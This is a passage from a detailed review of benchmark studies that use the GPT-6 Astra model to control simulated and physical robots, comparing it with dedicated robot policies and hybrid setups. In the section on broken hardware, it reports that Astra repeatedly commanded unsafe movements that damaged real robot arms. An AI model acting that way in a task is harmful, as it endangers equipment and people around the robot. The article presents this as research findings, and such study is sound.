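| Code for computing 3D positions, and no limit on decisions | 50.3 | 43.3% |

The full image history helps, for example, when the arm blocks the view of an object that was visible earlier. Moving the loop into Codex without that history did not help.

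Stopping each movement after 20 control steps, or about 0.8 seconds, limits the damage from a bad plan. The planning software occasionally produced a path that swept the arm across the table, and in the original harness Astra received no new image until the movement was over. With the limit, Astra could get a new image after the stop and correct the movement.

Depth images clearly improved grasping. In one set of 42 attempts, the gripper closed on nothing 41 times without them and 16 times with them. A separate neural network estimated the depth from ordinary images and was wrong by tens of centimetres, so Astra probably relied more on the relative distances between things than on the absolute values. In the final version, Astra could also choose points in an image and run code to calculate their positions in space.

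Using named skills instead of plain target coordinates lowered the score from 38.0 to 34.6. Raising reasoning effort from low to medium increased the score from 33.3 to 38.0, but high effort brought no further gain, at 37.4.

The largest gain was on long tasks, where Astra's score rose from 21.5 to 52.2. Astra also caught up with the dedicated policies on precision, where it had scored 12.7, about half of DM0.5's 24.8. Keeping every image and shortening the movements raised that score to 25.0, and the final harness raised it to 29.1. None of the top ten systems on Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard had scored above 28.3 on precision.

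This is good evidence that the original harness made Astra look clumsier than it was. The exact figures are less certain, because precision scores varied a lot between configurations. Wang and colleagues also chose their design using the same 111 attempts that produced the final score, so that score is probably a little too high. Even so, the overall success rate nearly doubled without any change to the model. Some of Astra's 8.5-point gain in Nvidia's Codex session may have come from the same sources.

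### Tasks that need memory

An image history matters most when the current view lacks information the robot needs. RoboMME, a benchmark of 16 simulated tabletop tasks, tests such cases. The robot may have to count its own movements, follow a hidden object as it changes places, pick an object it saw earlier or repeat a movement from a video.

Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, gave Astra a record of the whole attempt at every decision:

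$$a_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g,\ V,\ F_1,\ y_1,\ \dots,\ F_i)$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $V$ is any video shown at the start, $F_i$ contains the images since the previous decision, and $y_1$ is Astra's first answer. The answer $a_i$ gives the gripper's next position and rotation and whether to open it, close it or leave it alone. RoboMME's motion planner then moved the arm. The harness sent every third frame from the front camera (one per 0.15 seconds of simulated time), along with a wrist image, the gripper's position and the camera settings, but no depth data.

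Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts, or 92.1%. The other systems had different training and issued different kinds of command:

| System | Training on RoboMME | What it chooses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra with the whole attempt in context | None | Gripper positions | 92.1% |
| Human players | None | Ready-made skills | 90.5% |
| Astra planning for a trained VLA | Yes | Joint angles, from the VLA | 79.1% |
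| PonderPounce-9B with extra data | 14,400 episodes | Joint angles | 75.5% |
| PonderPounce-9B, best leaderboard entry | 1,587 demonstrations | Joint angles | 60.8% |

Jedlicki and colleagues warn that these gaps are between whole systems. The systems differ in how they move the arm, what they trained on and how much of the past they can use, so nobody can attribute the gaps to the model alone.

It is fairer to say that Astra matched the human score than that it beat it, because the 95% confidence interval for its result (90.1% to 93.8%) includes the human score. Jedlicki and colleagues also adjusted their system while working with the test attempts, which the interval does not account for. However, Astra had the harder job of choosing positions, while the human players chose skills from a menu and a planner with access to the simulator's hidden information carried them out.

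Two tasks produced 46 of Astra's 63 failures. In one, the robot had to move a cube the way a video showed. Astra succeeded all 21 times when the video showed the robot picking up the cube, but only 6 of the 29 times when it showed a push. RoboMME requires the gripper to be open at the end of a push, and in all 23 failures it was closed when Astra reported that it had finished. Astra had described the right kind of movement each time, so many of these failures may have had more to do with the open-gripper requirement than with memory.

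The other difficult task was to press a button to stop a sliding cube on a target at a particular pass. Astra succeeded in 54% of attempts and PonderPounce-9B in 82.7%. In 12 of its 23 failures, Astra pressed the button by accident while trying to hover just above it. In the other 11, it pressed too late. Astra did better at tracing a demonstrated pattern, succeeding in every attempt, compared with 12.7% for PonderPounce-9B.

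These results help explain Astra's weaker memory score on RoboDojo. Astra can remember only what the harness sends back to it, and the harness discarded all but the latest two sets of images. When Wang and colleagues kept every image, the memory score rose from 43.0 to 52.5, above DM0.5's 47.7.

More images help only a model that can interpret them. Jedlicki and colleagues also tested Astra with the skill menu the human players had used. More frequent images on some tasks and a corrected prompt raised its success rate from 77.8% to 92.3%. The same changes raised the success rate of GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model, from 30.8% to 31.9%.

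### Depth, demonstrations and touch

The harness tests show that Astra benefits from better information about a scene. To find out which information helps, Zhou and colleagues compared different kinds of depth data on four tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies the lighting, layout and camera angle.

With colour images alone, Astra succeeded in 47.5% of attempts. Adding the cameras' positions and optical settings raised this to 60%, and an accurate depth map raised it to 67.5%. A tool that returned the exact position of any chosen point did no better than the camera settings, perhaps because it gave Astra one point at a time, without the surfaces around it. Each condition had only 40 attempts, so the difference between the lowest and highest rates could be due to chance. However, Wang and colleagues' larger test found a difference in the same direction.

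Zhou and colleagues also asked Astra to estimate distances from colour images and camera settings. In three examples, its average error was between 1.9 and 3.8 centimetres. Errors of that size may be small enough for approaching a mug but too large for fitting a part into a tight slot.

Zhou and colleagues found that demonstrations raised or lowered Astra's success rate, depending on their format. They put a recorded example of the task in the model's context, without changing its weights. On five LIBERO-Plus tasks, Astra succeeded in 64% of attempts without an example, 78% with written steps alone, and 86% with a combination of video frames, written steps and recorded movements. With only the first and last frames, it succeeded in 46%.

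Zhang and colleagues found that examples lowered Astra's success rate on RoboDojo. Over 340 attempts, the rate was 22.9% without a demonstration, 17.9% with images and gripper positions, and 12.9% with a text description of the movement. The examples came from a different arrangement of the same task, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions that no longer applied. Another possibility is that Astra already understood the tasks and an example could not make its movements more accurate.

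Zhou and colleagues' examples also came from altered scenes, so a change of scene cannot be the whole explanation. The form of the example and the difficulty of the tasks probably matter too. In one LIBERO-Plus task, Astra kept trying to reach into a microwave from above, and a recorded movement gave it a better angle. Such a hint would help less with a tower that Astra keeps knocking over. Wang and colleagues found little overall benefit on RoboDojo, where a visual demonstration raised the score from 38.0 to 39.9 and a text version lowered it to 35.2.

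Zhou and colleagues tested Astra's use of touch on five tasks from UniVTAC, a simulated benchmark that includes inserting plugs and placing bottles. With cameras alone, Astra succeeded in 14% of attempts. Adding images from the touch sensors raised this to 30%, and giving the same forces as numbers raised it to 50%. Numbers are easier to use than a picture of pressure on a pad. When Astra inserted a plug, it could tell from a rise in force that something was blocking the way.

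A Tsinghua University team reported much better results on UniVTAC. According to Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), the team gave Astra a few demonstrations and touch-sensor images, and its average success rate rose from 76.3% with cameras alone to 93.8%. The gap between the two teams' camera-only success rates, 14% and 76.3%, is bigger than the difference either team found from adding touch. Zhou and colleagues used only five tasks and gave no demonstrations in their comparison, so the figures are hard to reconcile without running both systems on the same tasks.

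Zhou and colleagues made another benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, to isolate difficult movements. Its instructions are simple, so better understanding of language would not help much, but the gripper has to move and turn at the same time and line up precisely with an object. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts.

### Why rankings change between benchmarks

The dedicated model π0.5 appears in several of these comparisons, and its position relative to Astra changes completely:

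| Benchmark | Astra | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120 (direct action generation) | 66.3% | 28.0% |
| RoboDojo (original harness) | 22.5% | 6.9% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 83.5% | 83.9% |

One likely reason is that developers commonly train VLAs on demonstrations from LIBERO, the benchmark on which LIBERO-Plus is based, so a VLA may have trained on very similar tasks before the test. Zhou and colleagues partly made up for this by giving Astra demonstrations in its context. More training also helped on RoboMME, where PonderPounce-9B's success rate rose from 60.8% to 75.5% with nine times as much training data, cutting Astra's lead from 31 points to 17.

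Both kinds of test are fair, but they suit different uses. A factory that repeats one task can record demonstrations of it, so the right comparison is with a model trained on those demonstrations. For a household robot that will get new requests every day, performance on unfamiliar tasks is more informative.

The general-purpose models also had advantages in these comparisons. On RoboMME, Astra chose where the gripper should go and a motion planner worked out the path, while PonderPounce-9B produced the joint angles itself. On RoboDojo, the general-purpose models received a written description of each task, and the dedicated policies did not. However, GPT-5.5 had both the description and a planner on RoboDojo and still failed almost every time.

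The most important difference for real robots is that the simulator can pause while Astra computes a response. On RoboMME, it paused for an average of 18.3 seconds per call to the model. In one attempt at the sliding-cube task, the robot had to press the button on the cube's second pass, 6 seconds after the start. Without the pause, a first response that took the average time would have arrived about 12 seconds too late. Astra's 54% success rate on that task was therefore possible only because the simulator paused. The pause matters much less in tasks where objects stay still until the robot touches them, because a slow response delays the work but does not usually make it fail.

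## Pairing Astra with a dedicated policy or with robot code

On RoboDojo, Astra was good at working out what a task required but poor at precise or two-armed movements. The best dedicated policies moved better, so several teams tried combining the two. The idea is older than Astra. Zhou and colleagues describe Hi Robot, in which a vision-language model turns complicated requests into commands for a VLA, and Harness VLA, in which a planning model calls a VLA as a tool for steps that involve a lot of contact. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team's September 2026 study, is the broadest test of such a pairing with Astra. It covers six domains in simulation: grippers, dexterous hands, mobile manipulation, navigation, locomotion and humanoids.

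### How Astra corrects a policy

In the hybrid loop for grippers, π0.5 proposes 50 steps. Astra compares the proposal with the camera images, the task description and the history of the attempt, then either accepts up to 15 of the steps or substitutes up to five of its own. After the robot carries out the chosen steps, the cameras take new images and π0.5 makes a new proposal.

In the RoboDojo runs, π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the executed steps and Astra 14.4%. Astra's share of steps understates how often it intervened, because its corrections are short. If every stretch of π0.5's actions that Astra accepted had lasted 15 steps and every correction five, about a third of Astra's decisions would have been corrections.

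### Supervision on RoboDojo

On the ten RoboDojo tasks where hybrid control succeeded in 48% of attempts and direct control in 26%, published results for π0.5 alone, reweighted to the same tasks, give 15.7%. The pair therefore did better than either of its members. The Galbot Team took six of the ten tasks from the group where π0.5 does worst, which left a lot of room for improvement. Partial-credit scores on six of the tasks show where the gain came from:

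| Task | π0.5 alone | Direct | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold clothes | 29 | 40 | 100 |
| Put bottles in a bin | 80 | 36 | 100 |
| Build a tower | 38 | 12 | 64 |
| Imitate a sorting sequence | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Classify objects | 25 | 100 | 71 |
| Classify by spoken-language rule | 1 | 60 | 38 |

The sorting sequence is the clearest case of cooperation, since neither Astra nor π0.5 could do it alone. On the two classification tasks, where the hard part is deciding what goes where, Astra did better without the policy. Each score is based on only five attempts.

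SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, and several partners tested different amounts of supervision on the same benchmark. Their study, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), used a π0.5 trained on RoboDojo's tasks. The software converted the joint angles in π0.5's proposals into gripper positions to make the proposals easier to review.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Astra tokens (millions) |
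|---|---|---|
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 does the rest | 5.83% | 0.4 |
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | none |
| Direct control | 15.56% | 2.6 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's actions one at a time | 23.61% | 7.7 |
| Astra reviews them four at a time | 25.83% | 2.8 |
| Direct control with notes from demonstrations | 29.67% | 9.6 |
| Review, two at a time, with the same kind of notes | 54.17% | 19.3 |

Subgoals alone did not help, because an arrangement like SayCan's leaves every movement to the policy, and this policy usually failed at the movements whatever its goal. Success rose to 25.83% once Astra could accept, change or reject each run of four actions before the robot carried it out. The four actions are consecutive moves, not alternatives from which Astra picks the best, although Huxiu calls them "candidate" actions.

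The rise from 5.83% to 25.83% is the study's most quoted result, but it measures the gain over the weakest arrangement. Compared with direct control, the policy added about ten points, or a factor of 1.7. The Galbot Team found a factor of 1.8 on an easier selection of tasks. Some of the ten-point gain might be available without a policy, since direct control reached 20% when Astra could choose whether to send one, two, three or four movements at a time. When the commands were joint angles instead of gripper positions, the rate fell to 9.72%.

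The notes helped more than the policy did. Before the test, Astra studied the benchmark's training demonstrations and compiled notes for itself, which included instructions, example movements, reference images and small helper programs. The team then froze the notes, and Astra's weights never changed. The notes added 14 points when Astra controlled the robot directly and 28 when it supervised π0.5, so they helped more in combination with the policy.

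Extra time helped even more. Controlling the robot directly, with notes but no learned policy, Astra completed 81.9% of RoboDojo attempts when the team allowed ten times the usual number of steps. Most of the improvement came from retrying failed grasps and placements. In simulation, then, extra time can replace a dedicated policy. It is a less attractive substitute on a real robot, which may break something or overheat during the additional attempts. Even in simulation, extra time didn't help when a mistake couldn't be undone, such as when Astra knocked over a cup and spilled the liquid it was supposed to pour.

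### When the policy adds nothing

The ranking changed on ten tasks from RoboLab, the benchmark in Nvidia's Astranomy study. Direct control succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, hybrid control in 46 and π0.5 alone in 18. Two equally good systems would differ by three or more attempts about a third of the time, so the gap between direct and hybrid control is weak evidence that adding π0.5 did harm. Adding it did not help, but it could have improved Astra's result by only one more attempt.

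The Galbot Team attribute the contrast to how well the policy's training fits the task. For RoboDojo they used a π0.5 that had trained on the benchmark's tasks, so its proposals were often worth following. RoboLab supplies no training data for its test tasks, so π0.5 had to rely on what it had learned from other recordings of the same kind of robot. Astra may then have spent its turns correcting bad proposals. But the tasks also differed. RoboDojo has folding, stacking and two-armed work, while the RoboLab tasks were mostly picking up an object with one arm and putting it in the right place. The two benchmarks alone cannot show which difference mattered more.

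A third benchmark, RoboCasa, helps separate them. It tested the same π0.5 on kitchen tasks with a wheeled robot, including some tasks the model had trained on and some it had not.

| RoboCasa tasks | π0.5 alone | Direct | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, in π0.5's training | 13 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Multi-step, in π0.5's training | 3 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Multi-step, new to π0.5 | 1 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
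| All | 17 of 75 | 25 of 75 | 29 of 75 |

Hybrid control did better on the familiar tasks and direct control did better on the new ones, as the training explanation predicts, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The overall difference between 29 and 25 could easily be chance. The two groups of tasks also differ in difficulty, since Astra's own results varied widely between them even though it had trained on none of the tasks.

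Supervision can also spoil work that the policy would have done correctly, because Astra often intervenes when it should leave the policy alone. On its own, π0.5 succeeded in three of five attempts at setting a mug in a coffee machine and two of five at washing lettuce. Astra failed all ten attempts at these tasks with the policy's help and all ten without it.

### Hands

Astra depends more on a dedicated policy when the task involves continuous contact. In a small pilot, *VICTR* (2026) replaced a robot policy with Astra, which succeeded in 20% of attempts to put a square on a peg and in none at sorting. *VICTR* describes Astra as a capable planner limited by physical execution.

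The Galbot Team found the same weakness on a larger scale, in ten tasks for simulated five-fingered hands. It trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of each task, then gave every system the same five new cases per task. The average scores, with partial credit, were 61.6 for hybrid control, 44.2 for π0.5 alone and 16.6 for direct control. Hybrid control matched or beat π0.5 alone on all ten tasks, although Astra supplied only 12% of the steps. On the mug-hanging task, for example, hybrid control scored 82, π0.5 alone 62 and direct control 4.

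Astra most often corrected missed grasps, dropped objects and failed placements. In a separate test, Astra and π0.5 used two robot hands to stack disks on a peg, completing five of ten attempts. In one successful attempt, π0.5's proposed action would have released the small disk above the stack. Astra delayed the release, lowered the disk until it touched, then let π0.5 release it. Astra's assessments were also sometimes wrong. In the earlier set of tasks, it classified an egg lying on its side as upright.

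Direct control did worst at moving an object within the hand, the skill OpenAI's first robotics team had worked on with Dactyl. The Galbot Team compared Astra with policies that had learned each task by trial and error.

| In-hand task | Astra | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a cylinder turning with the target | on target 0.5% of the time | 76.9% |
| Keep a cuboid turning with the target | 4.4% | 63.5% |
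| Slide a cylinder to a position | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Slide and rotate it together | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The learned policies acted at every control step and used different sensor readings, so the comparison is not exact. Astra kept hold of the cuboid in all five runs, and its main problem was turning it too slowly. To rotate an object in the hand, some fingers have to let go and find a new grip while the others hold the object, and Astra tended to keep the grip it had.

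### Finding the way and walking

Astra needed no learned policy for navigation. It received one forward-facing camera image at a time, with no map or position reading, and moved in quarter-metre steps and 30-degree turns. It followed written directions to the goal in 39 of 50 episodes on one data set and 46 of 50 on another. When asked to find a type of object in an unfamiliar building, it succeeded in 28 of 50 and 41 of 50 episodes.

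Astra had the highest success rate in every comparison with five dedicated navigation models, though its narrowest lead was four episodes in 50. Two of those models also could not use their usual camera set-up.

Success rates hide how far the robot wandered. A standard measure, success weighted by path length, corrects for this:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ \ell_i)}$$

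Here $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $p_i$ is the distance the robot travelled. On the harder set of object searches, Astra succeeded 56% of the time but had an SPL of 22%. In its successful searches, the shortest route was therefore on average about 40% as long as the route Astra took. With written directions, this ratio was around 84%.

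Moving a humanoid's legs was far harder for Astra than choosing where the humanoid should go. On a simulated obstacle course, Astra had to specify 1,625 numbers for every half-second of motion, 65 for each of 25 moments. A learned controller then tried to follow that motion. None of the five attempts reached the goal. In the last, the humanoid stayed upright for 30 seconds but finished 6.5 metres short. A dedicated motion generator using the same controller reached the goal in 13 seconds.

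Astra did much better when it only had to choose a walking speed, a direction or a few target positions for the body, while pretrained controllers coordinated the limbs. It beat the published scores of three learning methods on 13 of HumanoidBench's 30 tasks, and it succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts on another humanoid benchmark. The controllers supplied much of the skill, and on HumanoidBench Astra also received the simulator's own data on the scene. Still, the results fit the pattern from the arms and hands that Astra can run a robot well if something else turns a small number of its decisions into coordinated movement.

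### Writing robot programs: ASPIRE

Ordinary code can also do that job. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe an Nvidia system in which a language model writes and debugs a program for each task. One of the team is Guanya Shi, whose interpretation of OpenAI's reorganization Fortune quoted. On most of its benchmarks, ASPIRE works like this:

1. The model writes a Python program from ready-made functions that locate objects, plan grasps and move the robot.
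2. The program runs in a simulator, and software records the inputs, results and images for each function call.
3. If the attempt fails, the model searches the record for the call that caused the failure, changes the code and tries again on a small set of practice layouts.
4. A fresh copy of the model tries to reproduce the repair from a written description. If that works, the description goes into a library for use on later tasks.
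5. The finished program runs unchanged on new layouts.

In one task, a household robot found a radio on a table but could not get to it. The record showed that the camera software had located the radio correctly, but the route planner was returning errors because the chosen stopping point was too close to the table. The model rewrote the program to try approaching from several angles. ASPIRE then stored the method as a general fix for planning errors near obstacles, so another program could use it for a different object.

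For tasks that this kind of repair doesn't fix, ASPIRE can add an evolutionary search. The model writes several different programs, runs them all, and bases the next batch on the best ones. With Astra, this raised the success rate on one task, pushing a book under a low shelf, from 22% to 96%. Astra's solution was to roll the book flat, let go and push.

ASPIRE depends on specialist tools. SAM 3 finds the outlines of objects in an image, GraspNet predicts where to grip them, cuRobo plans paths that avoid collisions, and PyRoki handles the arm's geometry. SAM 3 and GraspNet are trained neural networks, so ASPIRE still relies on learned perception even though it has no dedicated robot policy.

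Lu and colleagues changed only the language model in the system. Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 are Anthropic models. The LIBERO-Pro figures leave out the evolutionary search.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Pro, 60 shorter tasks | 62% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| LIBERO-Pro, 20 longer tasks | 48% | 87.9% | 97.9% |
| Robosuite, 7 tasks | 81% | 99% | 100% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, 2 household tasks | 88% | 96% | 100% |

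With the search, Astra averaged 96.0% over all 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks. ifeng's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) credits Astra with 99% on LIBERO-Pro and 100% on the other two benchmarks, but those scores belong to Opus 5.5. ASPIRE is good evidence both that better general-purpose models make better robot programmers and that a competitor's model can take the place of OpenAI's.

These percentages are not comparable with Astra's results under direct control. ASPIRE practised every LIBERO-Pro task on 15 layouts before being tested on 50 others. When the team used Opus 4.6 to write programs for longer tasks with only the stored library and no practice, the success rate was 31%, compared with 4% for an earlier coding system.

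Results on a single task can also be all or nothing. In three separate runs with Opus 4.6, the average success rate over ten tasks stayed between 59% and 67%, but the program for opening a middle drawer worked in every test layout in one run and in none in the other two.

This may be the most practical of the arrangements for a factory or a warehouse. Astra does its slow reasoning while it writes the program, which can then run without waiting for the model. But if a task needs a kind of sensing or movement that nobody has supplied, the model has to improvise or a person has to add it.

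Lu and colleagues also let Astra call the tools directly, one step at a time, to solve a Rubik's Cube with two real robot arms. As in OpenAI's 2019 work, a conventional solver supplied the moves. Astra worked on the first cube for 51 minutes without finishing it, then solved one in 39 minutes and another in 77. The 39-minute cube needed only five turns and the last one 25, so the time per turn shows the improvement more clearly. It fell from 17 minutes to three. A person provided written guidance and reset the scene between cubes. OpenAI's robot hand was far faster, but it had trained for months on that one puzzle.

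A general-purpose model can also write the code that trains a dedicated policy. Huxiu reports an example from Zhu Wentao, an assistant professor at the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo. After one instruction from a student, Astra worked in a simulator for a day and a half and trained a policy that makes a robot hand spin a pen. This is a single anecdote with no reported success rate, but the task requires the kind of finger movement that Astra handled worst when it controlled a robot directly.

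## Tests on physical arms and on humanoids

In September 2026, Thijs Simonian of OpenAI had Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge in red and blue using an SO-101, an arm that costs about $150 according to Huxiu. Astra planned where to put the brush and checked its progress through a camera. Williams shows the five attempts side by side. Altman reposted the video and asked for one too.

The video shows that a general-purpose model can steer a very cheap arm well enough to paint a recognizable bridge, without anyone programming the brush strokes in advance. But like Figure's 2024 video, it can't show how often the model would succeed, because the person who posts a video chooses what to show. Painting is also a forgiving test, because the canvas stays still, a stroke can land a few millimetres off and still be part of a bridge, and the picture doesn't have to meet an exact standard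 of success.

A success on the first try is not much stronger evidence. Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded a person doing a new task, gave the video to Codex and had Astra repeat the task with a robot arm. According to Huxiu, it worked immediately. But a system that fails two times out of three would also succeed on its first attempt a third of the time. Researchers have to repeat the same task and count both successes and failures to learn how reliable Astra is.

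### Twenty attempts with a block and a puzzle piece

Robocurve, a group that tests language models on robots, did this soon after Astra's release. It used two I2RT YAM arms, with one camera overhead and one on each wrist. At each turn, Astra received the three images and the arms' position readings. It then controlled both arms directly by giving target positions for the grippers.

In the block-and-bowl test, Astra succeeded 19 times out of 20, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 succeeded 8 times. Astra succeeded twice in 20 attempts at fitting a round puzzle piece into its recess.

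A confidence interval shows which true success rates are reasonably consistent with such a result. The Wilson interval, which *ManipScope* (2026) also uses for its small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of attempts and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the block, $\hat p = 0.95$ and $n = 20$, so the interval has its centre at 0.877 and extends 0.114 to either side.

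| Task and model | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Block in bowl, Astra | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |
| Block in bowl, Fable 5.1 | 8 of 20 | 22% to 61% |
| Puzzle piece, Astra | 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% |

Twenty attempts are enough to show that Astra was better than Fable 5.1 with the block, and far better with the block than with the puzzle piece, but not whether anyone could rely on it. Robocurve's result is consistent with a success rate of 76%, which would mean failing about one time in four, and with a rate of 99%, which would mean failing one time in a hundred. If Astra had succeeded in 190 of 200 attempts, the interval would have narrowed to between 91% and 97%. Even that interval would account only for chance, not for a different bowl, table or camera position.

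Astra came close in many of the puzzle attempts it failed. Huxiu describes it finding the piece, gripping its knob and carrying it to the edge of the recess, then failing to push it in. The recess has almost no clearance, compared with centimetres for a bowl, so a small error in position or angle can stop the piece. Astra had the same trouble with RoboDojo's simulated tube rack.

### Six harder tasks with a limit of 40 movements

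Robocurve followed with a much broader comparison in October. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a two-armed YAM robot. Six tasks came from RoboDojo: stacking bowls, putting three objects in a safe and closing it, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Every model attempted each task 20 times, and some repeated all the trials at several levels of reasoning effort. The team used the open-source framework described in *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026).

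Each attempt allowed at most 40 movements. Before each movement, one software guard trimmed any command that exceeded the arms' limits and another capped how far an arm could travel at once. The score was the furthest stage the robot reached, even if it later undid its work. In the safe task, for example, each object was worth 25% and closing the lid added the last 25%.

Astra graded the attempts from the video. This weakens the design, because Astra was also one of the models being tested and automatic judges of robot videos make a fair number of mistakes.

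The strongest models scored between about 45% and 48%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 48.4% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind, so they were effectively tied. Astra was among the stronger models but did not lead. The scores came mostly from partial progress, and complete successes were fairly rare.

Leet and colleagues found that the models rarely got stuck. They usually identified the right next step and a way to recover from a failed movement, but they ran out of movements or made an irreversible mistake. Grasping accounted for much of the wasted movement. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, two other OpenAI models, closed the gripper on nothing in 64% and 59% of their grasps, compared with 32% to 39% for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5 missed only 33% of the time but used an average of 6.7 movements to line up each grasp.

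To stack the bowls, the robot had to pinch a bowl by its side, because the bowls were wider than the gripper could open. Every model worked this out, but the bowl's wall was so thin that the gripper's reading was the same whether it held the bowl or had missed it. The stronger models consistently checked by trying to lift the bowl. The weaker ones often misread the number and used up movements grasping again at a bowl they already held. All five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their attempts, and none of the other four did so in more than 25%.

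When a stronger model scored badly, it had usually knocked something off the table, bumped the safe shut too early, or squeezed the curved pen lid so it shot out of reach.

None of the nine models got the robot to stand both bottles upright. In 180 attempts in total, it stood one bottle up six times. Leet and colleagues attribute this partly to their own set-up. They had placed the bottles so far away that the arms were almost fully stretched, and the interface limited how far the grippers could tilt.

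The limit of 40 movements lowered the scores, and Leet and colleagues expect that a higher limit would raise them. They describe a study by Jia and others on the same type of arm, with tasks such as assembly, throwing at a target and folding a towel. Astra succeeded in at least 80% of attempts in seven of that study's eight task set-ups, though it often took tens of minutes. On one assembly task, Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 all succeeded every time. Since GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 are in the weaker group in Robocurve's comparison, much of the difference between models there is in how efficiently they work.

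Leet and colleagues calculate that the record score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. That rate can't continue for long on this test, because one more doubling would bring the best score to 97%. It is therefore of little use for predicting how fast robots will master harder work.

### Broken hardware and a toy that a robot hand could not lift

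Other groups had more trouble with physical robots. Zhang and colleagues, whose simulated RoboDojo trials put Astra ahead of 40 dedicated policies, also began testing it on real arms. Leet and colleagues write that they stopped because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, which damaged the hardware. By then they had recorded 33 attempts at 12 tasks on three types of arm. One attempt, at stacking bowls, succeeded completely, and four others earned partial credit. In many of the rest, the arm still approached, grasped or carried the object.

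Astra's one success in 33 is not its success rate on the physical benchmark, because Zhang and colleagues kept between one and four attempts per task, from around the time of the safety stop. They call the material diagnostic. The bowl-stacking task still allows a rough comparison with Robocurve. Astra succeeded once in four attempts for Zhang and colleagues and at least 14 times in 20 for Leet and colleagues. With so few attempts, the gap could be due to chance. It could also be due to Robocurve's cap on the length of each movement, which blocks the sudden large movements most likely to break something. If the cap explains the gap, a simple piece of software made a big difference to what Astra could safely do.

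Robot hands with fingers were harder to use than grippers, as in simulation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes trials on a Tianji robot with two such hands. When Astra wrote its own code for picking up a toy, the robot never lifted it in the first round. The code failed again after Astra summarized its mistakes, and again after a person gave it a hint. When Astra followed human-written grasp scripts, the robot picked up the toy in every trial. The hand was therefore capable of the grasp, and the failures came from how Astra's code placed and closed the fingers. Small disturbances and the way the toy deformed also affected the result, as did overheating, which doesn't happen to simulated hands.

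*LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on how far simulated results can be trusted. It built physical and simulated versions of 16 household tasks, matched in appearance and physics, and ran Astra three times on each version. In both settings, Astra did well when it had to recognize an object, pick it up and put it somewhere. It did worse as the tasks demanded more physical interaction, and it never completed a task at the hardest level.

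Three attempts per task are too few for a precise comparison, since even three failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to 56%. Still, the same kinds of task caused trouble in both settings. A carefully matched simulation can apparently show what Astra is good and bad at, which makes the large simulated studies more informative about real robots than their critics might expect. But the percentages may not be the same on real robots, and an ordinary simulation may not be as informative as a carefully matched one.

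Few physical tests compare Astra with conventional robot software. One is the Toloka trial that Toropov describes, in which the task was to choose the right object. Astra reached 90% when it steered by camera, while a classical control system reached 30%. The task suited Astra because it depended on recognizing what the instruction referred to, an ability that would be much less useful in a factory that handles the same part all day.

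### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

The best evidence of progress between two OpenAI models comes from Ember-0, a physical benchmark by the robot infrastructure company XDOF. It has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, and each model attempts every task 30 times. XDOF runs six YAM robots in parallel and can finish all 480 attempts in a day, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). People, rather than another model, label the stages, missed grasps and collisions.

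GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 16 to 27 percentage points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

The tasks include pulling a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach, tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl, finding a hidden marker pen and moving a potato crisp without crushing it. The largest improvement was in picking up bread with tongs, where the success rate rose from 10% to 90%. That task accounted for 5 of the 21.6 points, but the gain was broad, as the average for the other tasks rose from about 20% to 38%.

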